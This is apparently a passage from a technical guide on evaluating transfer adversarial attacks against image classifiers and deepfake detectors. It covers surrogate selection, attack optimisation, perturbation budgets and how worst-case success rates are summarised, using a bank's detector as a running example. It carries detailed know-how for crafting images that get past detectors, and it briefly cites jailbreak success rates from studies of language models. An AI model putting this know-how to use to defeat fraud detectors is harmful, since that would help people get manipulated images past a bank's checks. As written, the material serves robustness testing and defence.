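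A shared architecture did not guarantee better transfer. In the earlier comparison of two surrogates, attacks from ResNet-50 succeeded about equally often against DeiT-B (52.4%) and Swin-B (52.3%), so neither seemed the easier target. Attacks from ViT-B succeeded 71.2% of the time against DeiT-B, which shares its architecture, and 76.7% against Swin-B, which does not. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to the training procedure, but that covers many choices, and it isn't possible to tell from their downloaded models which one mattered.

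Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied individual training settings of the target while keeping its architecture and data the same. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with examples built jointly on ten surrogates, with a budget of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move in each training step, had a very large effect:

| Target's learning rate | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
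|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

A model that failed on every transferred example withstood about half of them when trained with a low learning rate. This change is larger than any difference in the deepfake study, though the tasks and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. Weight decay and batch size (the number of images in each training step) also affected robustness, while momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) had little effect on models trained on the full dataset.

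Zimmer and Karame attribute the result to smoothness. Lower learning rates tend to produce models whose loss changes direction more abruptly, so their gradients align less well with those of smoother surrogates. But all the surrogates used default settings, and an attacker who trained some with a low learning rate might do better. The model also became weaker against the query attack, so its gain against transfer attacks doesn't mean it was more robust in general.

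Evidence conflicts on how much the choice of optimiser matters. *TREND* (2020) found that it significantly affected transfer, while Zimmer and Karame cite earlier work in which it had minimal effect on robustness. An evaluator who trains surrogates should therefore use the same optimiser throughout a comparison, or at least record which one was used.

A surrogate that matches the target's architecture and training procedure doesn't necessarily produce the strongest attacks. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports stronger transfer from surrogates whose training was stopped early, and concludes that a fully matched surrogate gives a highly misleading estimate of the worst case. Training length therefore belongs on the list of recorded factors, along with the learning rate and optimiser.

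### Random seeds and ordinary accuracy

Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different models, because the seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the training data. *TREND* measured the seed's effect by training ten models with different seeds for each of three architectures, then attacking each model with adversarial examples generated on the other nine. The number of examples that transferred varied very little.

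An average can stay stable even when the examples that succeed change. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* used a design that can detect this. The researchers built examples on two surrogates that differed only in their random initial parameters, sent both sets to 100 targets, and computed the share of examples with the same outcome for both surrogates.

Seeds also matter when a developer publishes one model and deploys another. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a simple defence in which the developer retrains the detector with a new seed and keeps one version private. Attacks built on a model with a different seed transferred less well but remained effective. A pair of models that differ only in seed also gives evaluators a useful reference point, since all other factors are the same.

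Ordinary accuracy is harder to control for because it partly depends on the factors under study. Among the deepfake detectors, those pretrained on ImageNet had an average AUC of 81.7% on the full mixture of manipulations, compared with 68.8% for those pretrained on face recognition. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random manipulated image above a random authentic one, so guessing gives 50%.) Any general tendency for accurate detectors to be better surrogates or harder targets would largely cancel out in the matched estimate. But if detectors of similar accuracy make similar mistakes, part of the pretraining effect could come from that similarity.

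Comparing only detectors with equal accuracy would leave mainly the worst ImageNet detectors and the best face-recognition ones, which may be unusual in other ways. It would also remove any part of the effect that works through accuracy. A better approach is to keep the main estimate as it is, publish each model's accuracy, and repeat the analysis without the weakest models. This check would be worthwhile in the deepfake study, where several detectors had an AUC below 60% on the full mixture.

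### When a full factorial design is too expensive

Few evaluators can train 60 detectors for one assessment. A smaller factorial design with two backbones, two kinds of pretraining and two training sets needs only eight, which form 56 ordered pairs. Each factor has 16 strata, of which 12 are usable. That is enough to look for large effects, but the jackknife gives a rough interval because there are just eight detectors to delete. The design also can't show whether a result holds for a third backbone.

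An evaluator interested in a single factor can manage with two surrogates and two targets. Suppose the bank's detector has backbone A. The team trains one surrogate with backbone A and another with backbone B, keeping everything else the same. It also retrains its own detector with backbone B, on the same private photographs, to serve as a second target. The success rates might be:

| | Target A | Target B |
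|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | 40% | 30% |
| Surrogate B | 15% | 20% |

Pairs with the same backbone average 30% and the others 22.5%, so matching adds only 7.5 points. Against target A alone, the matching surrogate does 25 points better, but most of that gap exists because surrogate A is stronger overall. It also does 10 points better against target B, whose backbone it doesn't share. The team needed the second target to separate surrogate strength from the effect of matching.

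If the team can't train any models, it can apply a statistical model to those it downloads. One simple version is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{s \to t} = \mu + a_s + b_t + \beta_1 B_{st} + \beta_2 P_{st} + \beta_3 D_{st} + \text{error}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline rate, $a_s$ is the general strength of the surrogate, and $b_t$ is the general vulnerability of the target. $B_{st}$, $P_{st}$ and $D_{st}$ equal 1 if the surrogate and target share a backbone, pretraining or training data, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The coefficients $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ estimate how much each shared property adds. The delete-one jackknife also works here, leaving out one model at a time instead of one detector.

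This version assumes that the effects add up, which is doubtful when rates are close to 0% or 100%, or when sharing a backbone matters more for pairs that also share pretraining. It also needs pairs in which the properties vary separately. If every pair with the same backbone also shares its training data, the evaluator can't separate the two effects and should either report one combined effect or train another surrogate that shares only one of the two properties with the target.

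If the budget covers only a few training runs, it makes sense to start with the factor the attacker is most likely to match. For the bank, that is the public image model, so the first comparison should be between a surrogate that starts from it and one that doesn't. Training one surrogate again with a new seed is also worthwhile, because if the two runs differ by 6 points, a 5-point gap between backbones is weak evidence of a backbone effect.

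## Making the attacks strong and the comparison fair

A low success rate, or a gap between two surrogates, can also come from faults in how the attack was implemented or run. The code may contain a mistake, the attack may stop too early, or the evaluator may have given one method far more computing time than another. The evaluator can find most of these faults without using the target.

### Checking the attack on its own surrogate

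The easiest check is to run the finished adversarial examples through the surrogate that produced them. If they don't fool the surrogate, their failure against the target is no evidence about transfer. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, checked three attacks this way on five ImageNet models and two ensembles. After the attacks, no surrogate classified more than 2.01% of about 500 images correctly. However, they measured this before clipping the images to the budget and rounding the pixel values, and either step can make a successful example fail. Checking the exact files that will go to the target is safer.

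Many faults don't stop the code from running normally. For example, Inception models expect pixel values between −1 and 1. One pixel level on that scale is 2/255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of only 4 levels instead of the intended 8. An attack can also exceed the budget if it clips each round around the previous image instead of the original, because the changes can add up. The evaluator should also measure the largest pixel change in each finished file.

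Success on the surrogate may be low because the attack isn't working properly, or because the surrogate was adversarially trained and resists a budget of 4/255. Raising the budget in steps helps to tell the two cases apart, because an attack that can change the image without limit should fool almost any classifier. If success levels off well below 100%, either the code is wrong or the surrogate's gradients are unusable.

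Passing the check is only a minimum, because an attack can pass it and still transfer poorly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM succeeded 99.6% of the time on the surrogate but only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time on seven other standard models. The gradient relevance attack succeeded slightly less often on the surrogate (97.5%) but far more often on the other seven (46.3% to 84.6%).

### AutoAttack and CW-EOT

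The deepfake study by Mamede and colleagues uses two attacks with different purposes. One is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020 as a standard test of white-box robustness. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and a query attack that alters random squares of the image. The standard version runs them in order, trying each one only on the inputs for which the earlier ones failed. Each adversarial example therefore comes from the first attack that fooled the surrogate, even if a later one would have transferred better. One of the losses also needs scores for more than two classes, so a two-class detector requires a modified version.

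CW-EOT combines two ideas. The first comes from the Carlini and Wagner attack, which works on the gap between class scores. If $Z_m$ and $Z_a$ are the surrogate's scores for "manipulated" and "authentic", the attack minimises

$$\max(Z_m - Z_a,\, -\kappa),$$

so it keeps pushing until "authentic" leads by $\kappa$. The second idea, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the loss over $K$ randomly altered copies of the image:

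$$J(x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f_s(T_k(x')), y\big).$$

Here $T_k$ is a random shift, rotation or similar alteration. Each round needs $K$ gradient computations instead of one.

The setting $\kappa$ helps to explain why an attack tuned only to cross the surrogate's boundary may transfer poorly. Suppose that, along the attack's path, the target's output changes only once the surrogate's lead for "authentic" reaches 3. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops at the surrogate's boundary and fails on the target, while with $\kappa = 5$ it succeeds. A larger $\kappa$ helps little if the attack moves in a direction that works only on the surrogate. EOT addresses that problem, because a change that depends on the exact position of a few pixels stops working under random shifts. CW-EOT's higher average success in the deepfake study fits this explanation, though the attacks differ in other ways.

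### When transfer beats a white-box attack

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including building examples on a surrogate. The best white-box attack therefore does at least as well as any transfer attack for the same inputs and budget. If a transfer attack has a higher measured success rate, the white-box test missed adversarial examples.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat a transfer attack that outperforms a white-box attack as a warning sign. Some defences make the target's gradients useless without removing its weaknesses. For instance, rounding the input makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, and adding randomness makes it noisy. A surrogate without the defence still has usable gradients, so an attack built on it can find weaknesses that the white-box attack can't.

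Suppose that, out of 1,000 manipulated photographs that the bank's detector normally catches, a white-box attack gets 120 past it and a transfer attack gets 200 past it, with 80 in common. The evaluator now has working examples for 240 photographs, so the true white-box rate is at least 24%, not 12%. Next, the evaluator designs an adaptive attack for the particular defence. The attack can get past a step with no useful gradient by treating it as if it returned its input unchanged, and can handle randomness by averaging over several runs with EOT. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that the first technique is ineffective against defences that clean images with diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise.

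*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a likely case of this problem. Zhao and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model before classification. PGD examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 13.1% of the time, not far above the defended model's 8.3% error rate on unaltered images. Examples built on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded 69.4% of the time, and those from CDA, which trains a generator to produce the changes, succeeded 62.0% of the time. They conclude that DiffPure's published white-box results gave a false sense of security. Their attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255, though, so the comparison with those results is strict only if the white-box test allowed changes of the same size.

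*Shared Vulnerabilities* divides the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. A detector with rates of 8% and 20% would score 0.4. The ratio helps when comparing targets that differ in robustness, and a value above 1 suggests that the white-box test needs fixing. But the ratio is a poor measure of risk, because a detector whose rates are both 2% scores 1 even though few attacks get through.

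A transfer test therefore supplements white-box and adaptive tests but can't replace them. If transferred attacks rarely succeed against a detector but white-box attacks often do, its protection depends largely on attackers not obtaining a copy of it.

### How much stronger optimisation matters

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the attack method most thoroughly in their benchmark, TA-Bench. With the same perturbation budget (8/255) and number of rounds (100), the targets' average accuracy over ten surrogates was 91.58% after plain I-FGSM and 42.42% after the best combination of methods they found.

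In each round, the stronger routine adds random noise to the image, drops random patches of the change made so far, and resizes, pads and shifts the result. It then takes a step with a momentum optimiser. It computes only one gradient per round, as I-FGSM does, so it adds little computation.

Noise alone lowered average accuracy by 2 points, to 89.32%, and the optimiser alone lowered it by 4 points, to 87.64%. The full combination lowered it by 49 points. An evaluator who tried only noise and the optimiser, one at a time, might have stopped there and missed most of that drop.

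Adding more methods can weaken an attack. When Li and colleagues also rescaled the pixel values, average accuracy rose slightly, to about 43%. The effect depended on the surrogate, with accuracy rising from 35.70% to about 43% for ResNet-50 but falling from 52.98% to 44.00% for EfficientNetV2-M. Using one recipe for the whole pool may therefore put some surrogates at a disadvantage.

A stronger starting point can also remove the apparent benefit of a new method. The table shows the targets' average accuracy when Li and colleagues added each of three methods to both routines. All three methods use the surrogate's internal features, either alongside its final output or instead of it.

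| Added method | With plain I-FGSM | With the stronger routine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |

With I-FGSM, NAA is the best of the three and lowers accuracy by 19 points. With the stronger routine, NAA makes almost no difference and FIA makes the attack much weaker. NAA also made little difference on 15 further targets, where accuracy was 52.65% without it and 53.48% with it. Some methods kept their advantage, including SGM, which gives more weight to the gradient that passes through a network's skip connections (links that bypass some layers). With Swin-B as the surrogate, SGM lowered accuracy from 45.24% to 24.27%.

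These gains were much smaller against adversarially trained targets. Three such models had an average accuracy of 96.25% after I-FGSM and 94.72% after the stronger routine. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the stronger routine lowered accuracy to 86.37%. For a defended target, choosing a better surrogate apparently matters more than using a better optimiser.

### Giving each method the same amount of work

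Some attacks compute many gradients per round and average them. VT, for example, adds random noise to the image and computes 20 gradients per round. Over 100 rounds, it computes 2,000 gradients, compared with 100 for I-FGSM, so VT could do better even if its main idea contributed nothing.

Li and colleagues tested this for VT and two similar methods, IR and TAIG. For each, they built a simple baseline with the same random alterations and the same number of gradients, but without the method's own contribution. All three baselines lowered the targets' accuracy more than the published methods did, whether the budget capped the change to each pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods' benefit may come mainly from altering the image and averaging the gradients.

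Zhao and colleagues applied the same principle to 23 attacks. They sorted the attacks into five categories by how they work, reduced each to its core idea, and compared it with others in its category. Earlier papers had often combined a new method with old ones, which makes it hard to tell whether the new method is better than the most similar existing ones.

Among the attacks that alter the input image, the oldest, the random resizing known as input diversity (DI), came out best. These are the success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, when each attack used five altered copies per round and a budget of 16/255:

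| Attack | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI (2019) | 69.8% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| VT (2021) | 67.1% | 95.4% | 92.5% |
| Admix (2021) | 53.4% | 86.7% | 83.5% |

Admix mixes in parts of other images, and its published advantage seems to have depended partly on using more copies than its rivals. DI stayed ahead in separate tests with 1, 5 and 20 copies and Inception v3 as the surrogate. All the targets were convolutional networks, so the ranking might differ for transformers.

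Giving each attack the same number of rounds isn't a fair comparison, because some attacks take much longer per round. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201, first for 100 rounds each and then for 30 minutes per batch of images. Over equal rounds, SMI-FGSM, which uses spatial information to steady the gradient, was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with input diversity. But MIDI-FGSM ran each round nearly twice as fast, so it finished ahead when both had equal time.

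Time is also an imperfect measure because it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. Gradient counts are easier to reproduce but leave out other computation. An evaluator can record both, and use time for the main comparison when the attacker has a real deadline or limited hardware. Otherwise, it makes more sense to run every attack until its success stops rising.

### Knowing when to stop

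The number of rounds varies widely across published attacks. Wang and colleagues use 10 for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, while Li and colleagues use 100 for untargeted attacks. The best number depends on the method. Zhao and colleagues found that untargeted attacks based mainly on momentum peaked within 10 rounds and sometimes got worse with more. In the targeted tests by Suya and colleagues, most attacks kept improving after the usual 40 rounds. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% in less time than Admix needed for 40 rounds, then fluctuated between 70% and 80%.

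A transfer attacker can't see these changes because they can't test each version on the target. They can measure success and loss on the surrogate instead, but Suya and colleagues found that neither reliably indicates success on the target. The attack fooled its surrogates on 100% of images almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising. Stopping at that point would have missed most of the success the attack could achieve on the target.

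The loss failed in a different way, because in the targeted test the surrogate's loss kept improving after success on the target had stopped rising. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked after about ten rounds, but the loss improved until the end of the run. An attacker who waited for the loss to settle would have sent weaker examples than one who stopped early.

A practical alternative is to use another model as a stand-in for the target. The evaluator saves the examples after, say, 10, 30, 100 and 300 rounds, tests each set on the stand-in, and uses the results to choose the number of rounds before attacking the real target. If the target might have been adversarially trained, a defended stand-in is worth adding, because testing only on an undefended one could lead the evaluator to choose far too many rounds.

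### The budget and the goal

A large perturbation budget makes most attacks look good. In TA-Bench, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the average success rate of the stronger routine from about 58% to 77%. Suya and colleagues found that almost every untargeted attack had a success rate close to 100% against standard models when the budget was large enough, which made it hard to tell good methods from mediocre ones. With a budget of 8/255, some stayed below 60%. Against an adversarially trained model, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points.

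*Shared Vulnerabilities* raises a more basic objection to the common combination of an untargeted goal and a budget of 16/255. Changes that large can damage an image enough to lower the accuracy of many models, even if the models share no particular weakness. The success rate then overstates genuine transfer, in which the surrogate and target respond to the same specific change. The paper therefore uses a budget of 4/255 for its main test. It also includes targeted attacks at 16/255, because general damage is unlikely to push an image into one chosen class. Targeted attacks at 4/255 were too strict a test to be useful, as most had a success rate of nearly 0%.

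A small perturbation budget doesn't guarantee a low transfer success rate. *Shared Vulnerabilities* reports an average rate of 80.4% at 4/255 against defences that clean the image before classification. The attack was a simple form of PGD with EOT, using a surrogate that contained the same general kind of defence. By contrast, the PGD examples that Zhao and colleagues built on an undefended surrogate barely affected DiffPure at 16/255. But the surrogate and target in the 80.4% test shared a classifier after the cleaning step, so an attacker without that classifier would probably do worse.

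The targeted test is no use for the bank's detector, because with two labels there is only one wrong answer to aim for. The bank's security team can instead use random noise as a control, raising or lowering each pixel value at random by the full budget and counting how many manipulated photographs get past the detector. If noise gets 15% past and the transfer attack gets 18% past, most of the attack's success may be due to general damage to the image. The bank would still have to fix the detector, since an attacker doesn't care why a photograph passes, but the team would learn little about whether the surrogate and the target share weaknesses.

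Two attacks with the same budget can also change an image by different amounts, and Petrov and Hospedales point out that one may transfer better simply because it changes the image more. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the image-quality scores imply a root-mean-square change of about 10 pixel levels for PGD and 15 for its momentum version, although both were capped at 16. DI's change was also about 10, so larger changes don't explain its advantage over PGD. Publishing the average change next to the cap lets readers make this comparison.

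### Tuning on other models and images

Most attacks have settings such as the step size, the strength of the random alterations and the surrogate layer to disrupt. The evaluator can't tune these settings on the target, so they need to use other models and images.

Li and colleagues tuned each method on 500 separate images, but against the same target models as in their main results. They also tested the methods on 15 new targets as a further check. On the original models, the best combination was SE, a method for transformers, with DeiT-B as the surrogate, which beat LinBP with ConvNeXt-B by only 0.2 points. On the new targets, both success rates dropped and LinBP led by 5.6 points. The drop doesn't measure the effect of tuning alone, because many of the new targets were larger or more recent models and untuned I-FGSM also did worse against them, but the results do show that a narrow lead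 on the tuning models can disappear on others.

The bank's rules already let the team set aside a surrogate for tuning. Setting aside two from different model families, along with a few hundred photographs, would be safer. Once the team has fixed the settings, it can return both models to the pool, since a real attacker could use the same model for tuning and for building examples. The photographs should stay out of the final test. Each method needs a similar amount of tuning, because a new attack tuned over 50 settings has an unfair advantage over an old one run with its default settings.

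### From the attack code to the target

An adversarial example may work in the evaluator's code but fail in the target's full system. Many targets resize or crop an image before classifying it, and Li and colleagues found that earlier studies often skipped these steps. For I-FGSM examples built on ResNet-50, skipping the targets' normal preprocessing raised the success rate from 12.2% to 13.8%, which makes the targets look more vulnerable than they are.

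The evaluator should treat preprocessing as part of the target. The attacker doesn't know its details, so the attack code shouldn't copy them unless the evaluator's description of the attacker allows it. Zhao and colleagues left preprocessing out of their standard tests and studied some forms of it separately as defences. That is reasonable for comparing attacks, but an operator needs results for the system as it will run.

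Saving the image can also weaken the attack. PNG and JPEG files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while attack code works with fractions. With the step of 1.6/255 that Wang and colleagues use, a pixel value of 120 becomes 121.6 after one round, and saving turns it into 122. Petrov and Hospedales warn that rounding can make an attack fail even on the surrogate used to create it. The risk is greatest for attacks that look for the smallest possible change, because half a pixel level may be enough to move the image back across the decision boundary. With a budget of 8 or 16 levels, the effect is probably small. Evaluators can avoid the problem by saving every image in the format the attacker would use, reloading it, and running both the surrogate check and the final test on the reloaded file. JPEG needs particular care because its compression changes pixel values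 more than rounding does.

An architecture's name isn't enough to identify a model, because developers sometimes release new pretrained weights (the learned parameters) under an old name. Torchvision, a widely used software library, offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50, with ImageNet accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9%. An attacker can download either, and the more accurate set won't necessarily make the better surrogate. Old code may load the older set without the evaluator noticing, so it is worth testing the current weights as well and recording the exact version of each.

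## Averages, best surrogates and worst cases

After running the attacks, the evaluator has a table with a row for each input and a column for each surrogate. Each cell records whether the adversarial example fooled the target. Different ways of reducing this table to a single figure can give very different results. In the deepfake study by Mamede and colleagues, the same AutoAttack examples have a mean success rate of 7% under one summary and 92% under another.

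### Three summaries and the attackers they describe

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the surrogate pool, which contains $S$ models, and let $C_t$ again be the set of inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack. Let $z_s(x)$ equal 1 if the example built on surrogate $s$ from input $x$ fools the target, and 0 if it doesn't. The source-averaged rate $A$, the best-single-surrogate rate $B$ and the pool worst-case rate $W$ are then

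$$A = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{ASR}_{s \to t}, \qquad B = \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{ASR}_{s \to t}, \qquad W = \frac{1}{|C_t|}\sum_{x \in C_t} \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} z_s(x).$$

The average success rate $A$, the best surrogate's rate $B$ and the worst-case rate $W$ always satisfy $A \le B \le W$. An average can't exceed its largest value, so $A \le B$. Every input that the best surrogate gets past the target also counts as a success in $W$, so $B \le W$. $W$ can't exceed 100% or the sum of the surrogates' separate rates, and it equals that sum only if no two surrogates succeed on the same input.

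$B$ averages over inputs and then takes the best surrogate, while $W$ takes the best surrogate for each input and then averages. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how much the results can differ, using attack algorithms instead of surrogates. If each of 100 attacks works on exactly one of 100 inputs, a different one each time, the best single attack has a success rate of 1%, but together the attacks succeed on every input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, also recommends taking the best attack for each input before averaging.

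Each summary describes a different attacker:

- $A$ is the expected success rate of someone who picks one surrogate at random and sends one example.
- $B$ is the success rate of someone who knows which surrogate suits the target best and uses it for every input, again with one attempt each.
- $W$ is the success rate of someone who can keep sending examples until one works or the pool runs out. Someone who could predict the right surrogate for each input would reach the same rate in one attempt.

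### A worked example

Suppose the bank's team attacks its detector with 1,000 manipulated photographs that the detector normally catches. Attacks built with surrogates 1 to 5 succeed on 40%, 15%, 12%, 5% and 9% of the photographs, respectively. The table shows the three summaries for all five surrogates and for the case where only surrogates 4 and 5 are eligible.

| Eligible surrogates | Source-averaged | Best single | Possible range for the worst case | Worst case in this example |
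|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 16.2% | 40% | 40% to 81% | 55% |
| 4 and 5 only | 7% | 9% | 9% to 14% | 13% |

With all five surrogates, the worst case would be 40% if surrogates 2 to 5 succeeded only on photographs that surrogate 1 also got past the detector, and 81% if no photograph got past with more than one surrogate. A worst case of 55% means that the other four surrogates add 150 photographs to the 400 from surrogate 1. The team can't work out where in this range the worst case lies from the five separate rates, so it has to keep the result for every photograph.

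The smaller pool might be the right one if surrogates 1 to 3 had been trained on the bank's private photographs. The detector is the same in both rows, but its worst-case rate falls from 55% to 13%. A reader therefore can't interpret a worst-case rate without knowing which surrogates were eligible and why.

Adding an unsuitable surrogate can lower the average without changing the best single rate or the worst case. For example, a sixth surrogate that never succeeded would lower the average from 16.2% to 13.5%. Using the average also means assuming that the attacker is equally likely to pick any surrogate, which is doubtful if one is much more popular than the rest. If attackers chose surrogate 1 in 60% of cases and each of the other four in 10%, their expected success rate would be 28.1%.

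### Worst cases for 60 deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues computed worst-case rates for two pools of surrogates. The full pool contains every detector except the target. The restricted pool leaves out surrogates with the target's exact backbone and those whose training data include all of the target's manipulated images. The table gives means over the 60 targets, with the number of examples available for each input in brackets.

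| Summary | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-averaged, full pool | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Worst case, full pool | 91.90% (59) | 90.01% (59) | 96.37% (118) |
| Worst case, restricted pool | 29.71% (30 or 40) | 62.59% (30 or 40) | 64.48% (60 or 80) |

The restricted pool varies in size because its rules depend on the target. For a target trained on one type of manipulation, the pool combines five other backbones, two kinds of pretraining and three training sets, which gives 30 surrogates, or 60 examples per input with two attacks. A target trained on all four types has four eligible training sets, which gives 40 surrogates, or 80 examples per input.

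The averages make most of these detectors look fairly robust, but in the full pool no target had a worst-case rate below 63.06%. CW-EOT is 12 points ahead of AutoAttack on average, but AutoAttack is slightly ahead in the full-pool worst case. AutoAttack seems to depend heavily on a few closely matched surrogates, because its worst-case rate drops by 62 points in the restricted pool, compared with 27 points for CW-EOT. In that pool, running AutoAttack as well as CW-EOT doubles the number of examples but adds less than 2 points.

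Half of the surrogates in the restricted pool still have the same kind of pretraining as the target, and shared pretraining had the largest effect of any property under CW-EOT. The 64.48% rate therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't have the target's backbone or all of its manipulated training images, but can reproduce its pretraining. That is a reasonable assumption if the target started from an ImageNet model, which anyone can download. If the developer pretrained the target on private data, the assumption is less reasonable, and the evaluator should also exclude surrogates that share this pretraining. The published summaries don't show how much this would lower the rate.

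The 19.52% average and the 64.48% worst case also come from different pools of surrogates. The average includes closely matched surrogates, which usually transfer better and which the restricted pool leaves out. The restricted pool's average is therefore probably below 19.52%, which would widen the gap between average and worst case.

### Could an attacker reach the worst case?

A developer might object that no real attacker could achieve 64.48%. The attacker would have to know which of 60 or 80 examples works for each photograph, and the only sure way to find out is to send them to the target. Mamede and colleagues accept this and describe their worst-case rates as upper bounds, not as the success expected without feedback from the target. Goodfellow adds that a service may ban an account that seems to be trying out several attacks.

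Adding a surrogate also never lowers the worst-case rate, so a big enough pool could make almost any detector look weak. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on language models, reports that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. By the same arithmetic, the chance would be 45% for 60 attempts and 69% for 118. Attempts on the same photograph aren't independent, but the number of attempts alone could still account for part of a high worst-case rate.

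The objection is partly right, because $W$ is an upper bound on the success of attackers limited to the examples in the pool. But it is also a lower bound on the target's weakness, since each success is a working adversarial example and other attacks might find more. $W$ is the best of the three summaries for judging whether such examples exist, but it may greatly overstate how often a particular attacker would succeed.

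Attackers can also do better than a random pick without trying everything on the target. Goodfellow suggests that an attacker could build several versions of an input and send the one that fools the most of their own models. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, tested a similar idea on 48 ImageNet models and 100 images. They scored each attack by how much it had to change an image to fool the target. A score of 1 means the transfer attack needed changes as small as a white-box attack did, 0 means it only matched a query attack with 2,000 queries, and a negative score means it needed larger changes than the query attack.

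The scores below are for input diversity (DI), and surrogates with architectures similar to the target's were not eligible.

| How the attacker chooses the surrogate | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 |
| The model most similar to the target, judged by its answers to 200 ordinary images | 0.18 |
| For each image, the surrogate whose changes work best on the attacker's other models | 0.38 |
| For each image, the surrogate that is really best against the target | 0.52 |

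Testing on their own models gave attackers about four-fifths of the possible improvement over a random choice. For the other two attacks in the study, the shares were about 62% and 77%. Maho and colleagues assumed that the attacker could find exactly how far to push each image to fool the target, which in practice takes a few queries. Their scores also measure the size of the change, so they can't be converted into success rates. Still, the results suggest that the source-averaged rate understates how often a careful attacker would succeed, even with a single attempt.

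A joint attack, which built an example on three randomly chosen surrogates together, scored 0.43, better than the most careful choice of a single surrogate made without the 200 preliminary queries. A one-shot attacker who picks surrogates at random can therefore still beat the average for single surrogates.

### Making the worst case fairer

The most direct answer to the objection is to report the success rate for the number of attempts the attacker has. For the bank's outsider, this is $R(5)$ on the pool-size curve, with the pool worst-case rate as the limit.

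An average and a worst case don't determine $R(5)$. The full-pool CW-EOT results, for example, rise from 19.52% with one attempt to 90.01% with 59. Each extra attempt adds no more than the one before it, so the first four extra attempts account for at least 4/58 of the total rise. $R(5)$ could therefore be anywhere from about 24% to 90%. Narrowing that range requires the results for individual inputs.

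Fixing the pool before attacking the target deals with a different part of the objection. Cox and Bunzel note that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible, so every worst case depends on which surrogates the evaluator selects. If the evaluator selects them in advance, nobody can add or remove surrogates afterwards to make the figure more alarming or comforting. The stopping rule described earlier is also acceptable if it is set in advance.

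The worst cases of two targets are comparable only if both targets faced the same number of attempts. In the restricted deepfake pool, detectors trained on all manipulation types faced 80 examples per input, while the others faced 60. Comparing the two groups' curves at 60 attempts would remove this difference, but not the differences between the surrogates.

A control can show how much of the worst case comes from repeated attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the need for one with language models. An earlier study had given 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per harmful request, but its baseline was a single attempt with the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered requests to one of the models 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly variable, and 83% succeeded at least once.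 The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model. The two studies judged success differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the method's apparent advantage over the baseline may have come from the extra attempts.

The evaluator can extend the random-noise control described earlier to many attempts. For each adversarial example, the evaluator keeps the size of every pixel change, randomizes its direction, and sends the result to the target. A photograph counts as a success if any of these versions gets through. Resending an unchanged photograph wouldn't work as a control for most detectors, since they give the same file the same score every time.

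Suppose the adversarial examples have a worst-case rate of 64%. If the control's rate is 5%, the number of attempts explains little of the result. If it is 50%, many of the photographs were probably so close to the operating threshold that almost any disturbance could push them below it.

The deepfake study has no such control. One would be useful because the detectors' average AUC on the full mixture of manipulations was only 75.3%, and many of the images they detected may have scored just above the threshold.

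*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends random perturbations for a different purpose, to check whether the main attacks missed any adversarial examples. It suggests trying a few hundred thousand on each of about a hundred inputs. If they find any that the main attacks missed, those attacks need improvement. The control described here needs the same number of random attempts as adversarial ones.

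### Average, worst and best accuracy in TA-Bench

Li and colleagues summarise their benchmark, TA-Bench, by the accuracy that targets keep under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. They first average the accuracy of all the targets attacked from one surrogate. Then they take the average, the highest and the lowest of these figures over the surrogates. For the stronger routine described earlier, the results were:

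| Measure | Targets' accuracy | Equivalent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over surrogates (AAA) | 42.42% | 57.58% |
| Worst surrogate (WAA), Inception v3 | 58.62% | 41.38% |
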